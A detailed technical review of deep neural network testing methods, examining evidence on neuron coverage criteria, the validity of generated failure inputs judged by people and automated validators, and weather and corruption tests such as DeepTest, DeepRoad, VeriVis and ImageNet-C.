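Here L is a loss that falls as the network's prediction moves away from the correct label y, unlike the training loss in the fast gradient sign method. The middle term is the L-infinity size of the change. The last term adds up, over the chosen layers l, how unevenly the activation is spread among the neurons, compared with an even spread U. If four neurons have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a layer's activation, this unevenness is about 0.45, and if each has 25%, it is zero. Reducing it activates inactive neurons, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives this term.

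The attacks' average success rate fell as λ rose, from 65% with λ at 0 to 53% at 1, 48% at 100 and 35% at 100,000. Part of this decline comes from the design, since almost any extra goal would make an attack less effective. The same applies to DeepXplore's lower counts. Still, the decline shows that raising coverage makes attacks succeed less often, so a tool that raises it should provide some benefit in return.

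Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the correlation between neuron coverage and attack success in 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two met their demanding standard for a strong positive correlation, which was at least 0.7, and 33 were negative. The results were more positive for ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 network, where five of the eight correlations were moderate, between 0.52 and 0.59. For most of the other networks, the correlation was weak or changed direction with the threshold, so a tester could not know in advance whether higher coverage would go with more successful attacks.

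One of their experiments shows how easily a tool can raise coverage by producing many mistakes of the same kind instead of a variety. They took 30 images of each digit that the network classified correctly and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but 45% of the network's answers were now "8". Images of an 8 tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the search could raise coverage by making the other digits look more like an 8 to the network.

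Neuron coverage can also miss combinations. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of two neurons in a driving network, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. One picture of both a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons and achieves full coverage, so coverage gives the tester no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns, but coverage can be complete after testing just one.

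The example depends on each neuron detecting one recognisable thing, which is itself doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found neurons responding to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars. If a neuron has no single meaning, activating it does not show that the tests examined any particular feature.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked instead whether networks with higher coverage are harder to attack. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from each of three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They measured coverage on the standard test images and compared it with two estimates of robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a change in the input can affect the output, and the CLEVER score estimates the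 size of the smallest change that could fool the network.

Dong and colleagues found a weak negative Kendall correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score, from −0.16 to −0.29, and no significant correlation between coverage and the Lipschitz constant. Leaving ties aside, a value of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs of networks. They also found no sign that larger gains in coverage went with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

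The result for 100 different networks is less directly relevant to finding failures than the comparisons of test sets are. The same images can give different coverage in two networks because one has more neurons or a different design. A tester usually has to choose tests for one network, and this result does not show how to choose them.

### The circular use of adversarial examples

Nearly all of these studies use adversarial examples to evaluate coverage, which makes some of the reasoning circular. A researcher proposes a criterion and shows that it rises when a test set includes adversarial examples. A tool guided by that criterion then finds more adversarial examples, which seems to confirm that the criterion detects faults. The argument never includes failures caused by ordinary conditions, such as fog or an unusual object.

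Negative results can have the same limitation. Harel-Canada and colleagues treat a successful attack as a detected defect, and Dong and colleagues measure resistance to small changes. A criterion that did not rise for adversarial examples but rose sharply for difficult real photographs would do badly in both studies. The studies are good evidence against the claim that neuron coverage helps to find adversarial examples, but they do not show whether it helps to find natural failures.

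Chen and colleagues partly filled this gap. They repeated their comparison with test sets that contained only original, unaltered inputs, and correlated coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. None of the 61 correlations across seven criteria was even moderately positive. In 45 cases there was no significant relationship, in 13 there was a weak positive one, and in three a negative one. The contrast is sharpest for surprise coverage:

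| Network | Neuron coverage, mixed sets | Neuron coverage, unaltered inputs | Surprise coverage, mixed sets | Surprise coverage, unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Dave (steering) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| DeepSpeech (spoken words) | −0.77 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

All values are correlations with the share of wrong outputs, and the surprise values use the likelihood version. The mixed sets contain Carlini-Wagner examples for the first two networks, images with randomly blocked areas for Dave, and adversarial recordings for DeepSpeech.

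Surprise coverage thus responds to altered inputs, including the randomly blocked road images, which can be made without gradients and look more like the result of dirt on a lens than an attack. But it was almost unrelated to the mistakes that the same networks made on ordinary data. A plausible explanation is that it detects unusual inputs, which is useful for some kinds of natural corruption, but misses ordinary-looking pictures that the network gets wrong.

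Chen and colleagues point out that many of their networks made few errors on unaltered inputs, so those test sets hardly differed in their share of errors. A random set of 1,000 digits would contain about 13 errors for LeNet-5. Even for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which was right only 71.42% of the time, random sets of 1,000 would usually contain between about 257 and 315 errors. In the mixed sets, however, the share of altered inputs could be anything from 0 to 100%. A modest link between coverage and errors on unaltered inputs would therefore be harder to detect. The result rules out a strong practical benefit in these tests, but not every benefit.

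### Natural changes in person detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested coverage on a more realistic task, finding people in crowded scenes. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person, on about 10,000 images from CrowdHuman, a dataset of indoor and outdoor crowds. They set aside another 5,000 images for finding failures.

Their tool altered the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of the reserved images, and could also flip, shift, scale or crop them. A separate part of the study used an attack called Daedalus, so the experiment covered both deliberate and ordinary changes. An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's score on it, divided by its score on the original, was at or below a chosen limit. This comparison suits the task because a detector can find some of the people in a picture and miss others.

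They then ran two versions of the procedure. One accepted every failure, and the other accepted a failure only if the altered image also had higher coverage than its original, measured by neuron coverage, boundary coverage or strong activation coverage. This is close to a direct test of whether coverage is needed, since the rest of the procedure stays the same. For any given set of altered images, the coverage condition can only reject failures, so it would be worth having if the failures it kept were more useful.

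The procedure found several thousand failures. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added them to the training data and compared the retrained detectors on clean, adversarial and corrupted images. Detection scores improved, but the researchers found no evidence that any of the coverage measures contributed to the improvement. This study provides stronger evidence about ordinary changes than the attack studies do, though the researchers tested only one type of detector and judged the failures by how useful they were for retraining.

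The study also tests a narrow use of coverage. The condition compares one altered image with its own original, whereas DeepXplore checks whether an image adds coverage to the whole test set. Suppose an original image activates neurons A, B and C of a four-neuron network, and the altered image activates only D. Together they cover all four neurons, so DeepXplore would count the altered image as progress. The person-detection procedure would reject it because its own coverage is 1/4, compared with 3/4 for the original. The study therefore provides little evidence about coverage as a way of building a varied test set.

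### Using neuron outputs to choose real inputs

Neuron outputs can still help with natural data if the tester uses them to estimate the network's accuracy under real conditions, rather than to collect as many failures as possible. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* assumes that a developer has collected many real inputs from the place where the network will work, but can label only a few. Labeling one medical scan correctly, for example, may require a biopsy.

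The method records the outputs of the neurons in the last layer before the answer and divides each neuron's range into equal sections, much as k-multisection coverage does. It then chooses a small sample in which the outputs are distributed as they are in the full collection. Coverage, by contrast, counts a section the same whether it contains one real input in ten or one in a million.

In experiments with three types of network, this approach needed only about half as many labelled inputs as random sampling to produce an equally precise estimate. Information from the neurons was therefore useful, even for ordinary data. But the gain came from representing real conditions in the right proportions, and such a sample usually contains very few rare scenarios.

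### A layer-wise criterion and the 2026 review

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues replied to the criticism of neuron coverage with a criterion that treats each layer as a whole rather than checking neurons one by one. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the tests and how they vary together. This addresses the objection that neurons work in combination. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, a test in which they don't counts as new, even if both have been active many times before.

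The January 2026 review *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* questioned whether the layer-wise measure is a proper coverage criterion. Testers normally expect that adding tests won't lower coverage and that the order of the tests won't change it. The review argues that the measure does not reliably meet either expectation. It also questions how the quality of test sets was judged in the 2023 experiments, which again raises the problem of judging a criterion without an independent measure of test quality.

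The difficulty with growing test sets arises because adding a test can lower the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a neuron outputs 0 and 10 on two tests, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. If it outputs 5 on a third test, the variance falls to about 16.7. A score based directly on variance would therefore fall, even if the third test were a real photograph that the network gets wrong.

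## How many of the reported failures are real errors?

A failure judged against a seed's label is false if the altered image is no longer valid or now deserves another label.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not look realistic, since an edited picture of a dog may look very odd and still clearly show a dog. An invalid input has no correct label. If a tool brightens a handwritten 5 until the whole image is white, the classifier still returns one of its ten labels and the tool records a failure. Riccio and Tonella contrast classifiers with a square-root function, which can reject a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even for a photograph of a car.

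If a tool bends the lower stroke of a 5 until it closes, the image is still valid but now shows a 6. A network that classifies it as a 6 is right, but the tool counts this as a failure. If a developer then adds the image to the training data under its old label, this trains the network to classify a 6 as a 5.

### The judgement of 220 people

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (by Dunn and colleagues) generate images with a neural network. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, moves their control points and converts the result back into pixels.

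The researchers ran the tools on one network for each of three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers). Each tool produced 100 failures for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to represent the photographs. To save computing time, they used a single starting class per dataset, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and "pizza" for ImageNet.

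The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Two of them looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image did not show one. For ImageNet, they chose between the original class, the class that the network had predicted, another real object and no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it:

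| Dataset | Tool | Valid | Label kept, among valid images | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
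| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On house numbers, about 61% of DeepXplore's reported failures were true ones, compared with 48% for DLFuzz and 8% for Sinvad. These shares exclude the many images on which the assessors disagreed. For DeepXplore, the assessors agreed on 68 of the 100 images and judged about 41 of those 68 to be true failures. Depending on the other 32 images, the real share could be between 41% and 73%.

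The last column may also be slightly too strict, because Riccio and Tonella count an image as a true misclassification only if it kept the seed's label. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network answers "7", the network is still wrong, but the error isn't counted.

The figures for DeepXplore come from a modified version of the 2017 tool, which Riccio and Tonella altered to look for a misclassification by one network. This version probably preserves fewer labels than the original because it has no other networks to help keep the label correct. Its lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black.

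DLFuzz's result on house numbers is surprising, because its changes are small and its developers had found no changed labels in 2018. The dataset may be one reason for the difference. SVHN pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may misread them even before a tool alters them. Small changes can also add up. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel-changing tools either set no limit on distance from the seed or limit only each single change.

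### Small changes and certain labels

DLFuzz had the highest share of true failures on MNIST and the second highest on ImageNet. But Riccio and Tonella say that tools of this type mainly produce adversarial inputs, which a camera would seldom record unless it malfunctioned. They therefore consider DeepXplore and DLFuzz more useful for security testing than for functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job in normal use. Their description fits DLFuzz very well but DeepXplore less so, because DeepXplore simulates dimmer light and dirt on the lens, which are ordinary conditions even if the search can exaggerate them.

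This points to a trade-off between the size of a change and the certainty of the label. Small pixel changes usually leave the correct label unchanged, but they test little beyond the original images. Changing a digit's shape or an object's background can reveal more about what the network has learned, but it can also change the correct answer.

Sinvad would have looked very successful if testers had checked only whether its images were recognisable. People recognised 90% of its house numbers as digits, but only about 6 of those 67 images still showed a 5. Sinvad searches for images that the network does not label as a 5, and one easy way to find them is to draw a different digit.

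The trade-off is more severe for some tools than for others. All 20 of the pizza pictures from Feature Perturbations were valid and kept their label, although the tool can change shapes and backgrounds. Riccio and Tonella think this is because the tool, unlike Sinvad, keeps the generating network's internal values within the range seen in training. But 20 pictures of one class are a small sample. A tool that kept the label only 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of keeping it in all 20.

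More recent generators have not removed the problem. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers w into a picture. They made the pictures more typical by moving w towards its average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ at 1, the list is unchanged. Lower values of ψ move it closer to the average, so the pictures look more realistic but also more alike. Two people then judged 25 failures for each setting, without knowing which setting produced them. They answered whether each image was a valid example of its original class, a single question that covers both whether the image was recognisable and whether its label still applied.

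The share of valid images depended strongly on the dataset. It was 44% to 80% for MNIST, 88% to 100% for pictures of clothing, and 52% to 68% for CIFAR-10. The assessors therefore rejected roughly a third to a half of the CIFAR-10 failures, even though all these images had passed an automatic check.

The MNIST results show the trade-off within a single tool. Without any pull towards the average, 11 of 25 images were valid. At ψ = 0.6, 20 were valid, but the average visual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The increase from 11 to 20 is fairly large for such small samples, but the drop to 17 at ψ = 0.5 could easily be chance.

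False failures may also become more common as networks improve. Riccio and Tonella report that in their earlier study with human assessors, failures generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those for a poor one. A likely reason is that a good network makes fewer mistakes near the seed, so the tool has to change the image more before the network's answer changes.

### Automated validators

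People can't inspect every image when a tool produces tens of thousands, so researchers have tried to automate the check. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from that list. After training on digits, it rebuilds digits well and other pictures poorly. Dola and colleagues chose the level of rebuilding quality that best separated digits from unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing, and called every test below it invalid.

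By this measure, 42% of the tests from three tools were invalid on average. The rates varied widely:

- All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid.
- For DeepXplore on MNIST, more than 90% of the tests with a rectangular obstruction were invalid, but under 1% of those with dirt patches. Lighting gave 94% and 63% for two of the networks and under 1% for the other two.
- For DLFuzz, the rate was between 36% and 46% for three MNIST networks and under 1% for the fourth.

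Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, another model that estimates how probable a picture is, given the training data. It rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST, although the first validator had accepted most of them.

Human judgement suggests that both validators were too strict with DLFuzz. Riccio and Tonella applied the autoencoder check to their own images and found that it rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that both assessors had recognised. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so even faint noise makes an image unlike the training data, although people can still read it. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) describes a related weakness in generative models, which learn the features of images and easily filter out pixel-level changes.

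The results were even worse for DeepXplore's digits. The assessors agreed that 18 were invalid and 75 were valid. The autoencoder check accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected 65 of the valid ones. SelfOracle, a validator from research on self-driving cars, also accepted all 18 and rejected 60 of the valid ones. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four Sinvad pictures that the assessors judged to show no real object. These pictures combined familiar textures into something meaningless, which an autoencoder trained on ImageNet's varied photographs could still reconstruct.

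Averaged over the tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good overall match. But most of the images were valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time by the same averaging. On this evidence, neither validator is a reliable substitute for a person, and the 42% figure is not a good estimate of how many tests people would find unrecognisable.

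To generate better tests, Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search would favour images like the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. However, the autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so here too people might not see the same improvement.

The coverage findings do not depend on whether people could recognise the images. In one example, 100 "valid" DeepXplore tests covered 69% of a small network's neurons, and 100 "invalid" ones raised this to 81%. Images unlike the training data can therefore increase coverage, so selecting tests for coverage can favour such images. Across all the networks, tools and criteria, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. The share falls to about 59% without DeepConcolic, which accounted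 for a third of the comparisons and had no valid tests.

### Failures outside the training distribution

These validators measure whether an input is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the network's training data. Some researchers consider this a reason to discount a failure even if the image is recognisable. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) used 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs to study whether a reported error comes from a defect in the model or from an outlier that the model can't handle because it lacked suitable training data.

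Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, measured how many reported errors disappear when unusual tests are excluded. He scored how unusual each test was and set the limit so that 99% of the training data would pass. On CIFAR-10, a search guided by neuron coverage reported 24,646 errors without this limit and 10,983 with it, a reduction of 55%. With k-multisection coverage, the reduction was only 10%, from 3,656 errors to 3,299. On MNIST, the reductions were 13% for neuron coverage and 8% for k-multisection coverage. Neuron coverage therefore did worse by this measure, at least on CIFAR-10.

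The distinction helps in deciding how to repair a network. Berend and colleagues found that retraining gave results up to 21.5% better when the errors were chosen with the data distribution in mind. In the 2021 experiments, this approach beat retraining on randomly chosen errors by about 10%, while retraining only on out-of-distribution errors lowered accuracy by an average of 55%. Berend measured these effects on other tool-generated errors, so the results do not show how the retrained networks would perform on new photographs.

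A serious objection to discarding out-of-distribution failures is that a system in use will meet such inputs too. If the training data contain almost no fog, a foggy road is out of distribution, but it still has a correct steering angle. The same is true of the white trailer against a bright sky that Pei and colleagues used to introduce DeepXplore. Missing training data may explain why the network fails on these inputs, but the car still has to handle them. A filter based on similarity to the training data could remove the natural corruptions and rare scenarios that would count as findings beyond adversarial examples.

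Dola and colleagues suggest a design that would partly answer this objection. A detector would check each input before it reaches the network, and the system would return an error for anything out of distribution. Testers could then test the network only on familiar inputs and test the detector separately. This works well if the system can safely refuse to answer, as a program that sorts photographs usually can. A moving car needs a safe alternative, such as slowing down or handing control to a driver, and it may need one even on ordinary journeys, because many of them include some unusual scenes.

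The detector would also need to catch the inputs that the network gets wrong, which are not always the unusual ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that researchers should judge such monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions. In its experiments, a monitor that was very good at detecting out-of-distribution data could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on that task did not identify the one best at detecting errors. For example, a monitor could stop the car for a strange scene that the network handles correctly but let through an ordinary-looking scene that the network gets wrong.

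## Who first showed failures under rain, fog and changed lighting?

Testing tools began to report steering errors in fog and rain in 2017. Vision researchers had already been degrading test images for some time, and who showed failures first depends on whether the change was to blur, lighting or weather.

### Image-quality studies of 2016 and 2017

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four ImageNet classifiers on degraded photographs more than a year before the DeepXplore preprint appeared in May 2017. They applied blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, each at nine to eleven levels, to 10,000 photographs, ten from each class. They chose these changes because cameras and storage often degrade pictures, while a network is unlikely to meet adversarial noise in practice.

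In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat, but labelled it "toy poodle" after slight blur and "chow-chow" after added noise. All four networks lost much of their accuracy under moderate blur. At the second-strongest noise level, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. Reduced contrast had little effect on accuracy, and compression hardly affected it until the quality was very low.

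Other groups were working on the same problem. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (March 2017) and *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (May 2017) already cite separate studies of blur and of distorted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise several of these early results in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016) found that retraining a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) compared networks with people on noisy and deformed images and found that the two made different patterns of errors.

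Failures under blur and noise were therefore known before the first testing tool appeared. It is less clear whether failures under changed brightness were known, because Dodge and Karam changed contrast but did not make whole pictures lighter or darker. They also did not test weather. Engineers knew that rain could make a self-driving car fail, since one had crashed in the rain during a competition in December 2014, but a single crash does not show how often a network fails.

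### Fog and rain in DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, introduced a tool for testing steering networks under such conditions in August 2017. It needs only one network and alters road images in nine ways:

- It changes brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel, and contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same factor.
- It shifts, enlarges, shears or rotates the picture to imitate a different camera position or a moving object.
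- It applies filters for blur, fog and rain. The fog and rain filters combine effects from Photoshop, a photo-editing program.

The listed brightness settings only lighten the picture, by 10 to 100 levels, so DeepTest did not repeat DeepXplore's test on a darkened road.

The researchers tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online school. The steering angles go up to 25° in either direction, and the researchers rescaled them to between −1 and 1.

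The test oracle was the metamorphic relation that such changes should leave the steering angle nearly the same. Tian and colleagues based the tolerance on the network's usual error:

(θ_label − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ_label is the angle recorded for the original image, θ_altered is the angle the network predicts for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Rambo's MSE was 0.05, so a λ of 5 allows a squared error of 0.25, which is an error of 0.5 on the rescaled range, or 12.5°. With the same λ, Epoch's MSE of 0.10 allows an error of 17.7°. A less accurate network gets a wider tolerance, so failure counts are a poor way to rank networks.

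The rule compares the network's answer for the altered image with the label, so a network that already steered wrongly in clear weather can also count as failing in fog. This was probably not the main source of failures, because the altered images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, equivalent to an error of about 16°, while their originals had an MSE of 0.035, or about 5°.

With λ at 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures:

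| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Shift | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Enlargement | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Coverage-guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

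One sentence in *DeepTest* swaps the totals for rain and fog, but both of the paper's tables agree with the figures above. Rambo's failures in fog make up 65% of the total, so the headline figure of thousands of failures depends heavily on one network and one filter. Rambo works from the differences between three successive frames, and fog may weaken those differences by reducing contrast.

The small counts for simple changes such as brightness and blur are not comparable with those for fog, because Tian and colleagues filtered the results for simple changes but not those for fog, rain or the coverage-guided combinations. They counted simple changes only at settings where the network's MSE stayed within 0.03 of its MSE on the original images. They did this because the right steering angle may well be different after a change such as a 30° rotation, so the metamorphic relation no longer applies.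 The filter removes many false alarms, but it also removes any setting that harms the network on most images, even if the road is still clearly visible.

The tolerance λ matters more for rain than for fog. Doubling it to 10 reduces the fog failures from 4,448 to 2,801, the rain failures from 741 to 63, and the simple ones from 330 to 3. Most of the fog failures were therefore large steering errors, while most of the rain failures were moderate.

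Tian and colleagues inspected the reported failures and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate was about 8% for simple changes, 6% for coverage-guided combinations, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate, and they used no independent assessors. But fog and rain filters don't move the road, so these labels are probably more reliable than those of tools that redraw the object in the picture.

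### Snow and rain from a generative network

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues objected in *DeepRoad* (February 2018) that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. Its fog resembled smoke over a dimmed picture, and its rain was just lines, without the blur of a wet camera. They used a generative network to learn from video how bad weather looks.

The network has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that should describe the scene regardless of weather, and a generator turns the list back into a picture. To add snow, DeepRoad passes a clear road image through the clear-weather encoder and then the snow generator. During training, other networks score whether the results look like real snowy frames. The system must also convert a picture to snow and back with little change, so it does not need photographs of the same road in both conditions.

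Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a video of a snowy drive and 1,000 from a video of heavy rain. They then converted sunny highway footage and compared each network's answers before and after. This rule needs no labels, but it misses a network that is equally wrong in both kinds of weather. The table gives the number of frames for which the two answers differed by more than each limit:

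| Weather and network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn's results look suspicious. Every one of its 5,279 rain failures exceeded 40°, which is four-fifths of the full steering range that Tian and colleagues give for the Udacity data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. It may also have done badly because it calculates how parts of the picture move between frames. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so raindrops and textures may jump about in ways they would not in real video. In that case, many of the failures would come from DeepRoad's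 conversion and would not show how Autumn handles rain.

The results for Chauffeur and Rwightman are more credible evidence. Both models had many disagreements above 10° but far fewer above 30°, as one would expect if bad weather usually disturbs the steering a little and occasionally a lot.

### Trying every setting

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, December 2017) presented VeriVis, a much simpler search tool from DeepXplore's developers. VeriVis tries every distinct image that a chosen transformation can produce, which is possible because digital images have a limited number of pixels and brightness levels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, rotations between −2° and 2° produce at most 95,496 distinct results, and brightness changes of up to 100 levels in either direction produce 200.

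VeriVis tested twelve transformations on six ImageNet classifiers, four steering networks and five commercial image-recognition services. It doesn't need gradients or neuron coverage, so it can test a service whose network is secret. If it finds no failure for a picture, the network handles every setting of the transformation within the tested range for that picture. DeepXplore and DeepTest cannot guarantee this.

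Averaged over ten pictures, the ImageNet classifiers changed their answer at 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness levels. The commercial services changed theirs at 25 to 101 levels, but not all of these changes were errors. VeriVis counted any change in the top label, and a service that returns "spider", "arachnid" and "invertebrate" for one picture may only have swapped one correct answer for another. For one of the classifiers, the number of failures fell sharply when Pei and colleagues also accepted the label that had originally come second.

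VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient search based on DeepXplore's. That ratio overstates VeriVis's advantage, because a complete search counts every failing brightness level, while a gradient search tries only some. But the result confirms that a tester did not need gradients to find a failure like the one on the darkened road.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about rotations and shifts. Their work also dates from December 2017, though they later revised it. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first showing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts could fool classifiers of digits and small photographs. Their own contribution was to compare ways of finding the failures. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture, and measured the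 accuracy that remained:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search did no better than a single random change. The network's error rises and falls many times as the picture rotates, so a search that only climbs gets stuck on a low peak. VeriVis showed something similar for brightness, with no obvious pattern in the levels that caused failures. Gradient attacks are poorly suited to changes with only one or two settings, though they work well when they can adjust every pixel separately.

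### Whether coverage guidance was necessary

DeepTest used neuron coverage to guide which image transformations it combined. It applied two randomly chosen transformations to a seed image and kept the new image if coverage rose. It then repeated the process on the new image, giving priority to the transformations that had raised coverage. From 100 seeds, it generated 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

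These combinations produced only 13% of the failures DeepTest found. The others came from adding fog or rain, or from making a single simple change, none of which required coverage. DeepRoad and VeriVis also found their failures without using coverage.

The combinations had a high failure rate, 61% if all 820 failures came from the 1,339 generated images. But images shifted, enlarged and brightened several times would probably cause many failures however the tool chose the changes. Tian and colleagues found that guided images scored up to 22% higher on coverage than unguided ones, but they did not compare failure rates. A fair test would apply the same number of random changes, at the same strength, to the same seed images.

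DeepTest also justified neuron coverage by its correlation with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for Epoch (0.78) but weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). Even a strong correlation would only show that different neurons are active when the car turns left or right. It wouldn't show that coverage helps find errors, because the steering angle changes in correct turns as well as wrong ones.

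The best argument for guided testing is that combinations of image changes matter and there are too many to test them all. VeriVis found more failures when it combined blur, brightness and shifts than the counts for each change alone would suggest. A guide to promising combinations would therefore be useful, but DeepTest does not show that choosing them by neuron coverage works better than choosing at random.

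### A benchmark with fixed severities

Vision researchers began testing for the effects of weather in July 2018, when *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C. The final version, from 2019, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, brightness, and several kinds of noise and blur.

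Hendrycks and Dietterich measure a network's average probability of being right when the picture and the corruption are both random, whereas an attack looks for the worst case. To compare networks, they add up a network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older classifier. For example, if the five error rates add up to 2.0 for a new network and 4.0 for AlexNet, the new network's corruption error is 50%.

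On clean photographs, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Its corruption error, the same comparison on corrupted photographs, was 57% for brightness, 66% for fog, 75% for frost and 78% for snow. Its advantage over AlexNet was nearly as large in changed light, smaller in fog and much smaller in snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network's error rate rose from clean to corrupted photographs, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate overall.

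DeepTest's failure counts are not a sound basis for comparing networks. Rambo failed 4,112 times in fog and Epoch failed 135 times, but DeepTest applied a different error tolerance to each and published only one fog severity. ImageNet-C tests every network on the same pictures and reports error rates, which show how common the failures are.

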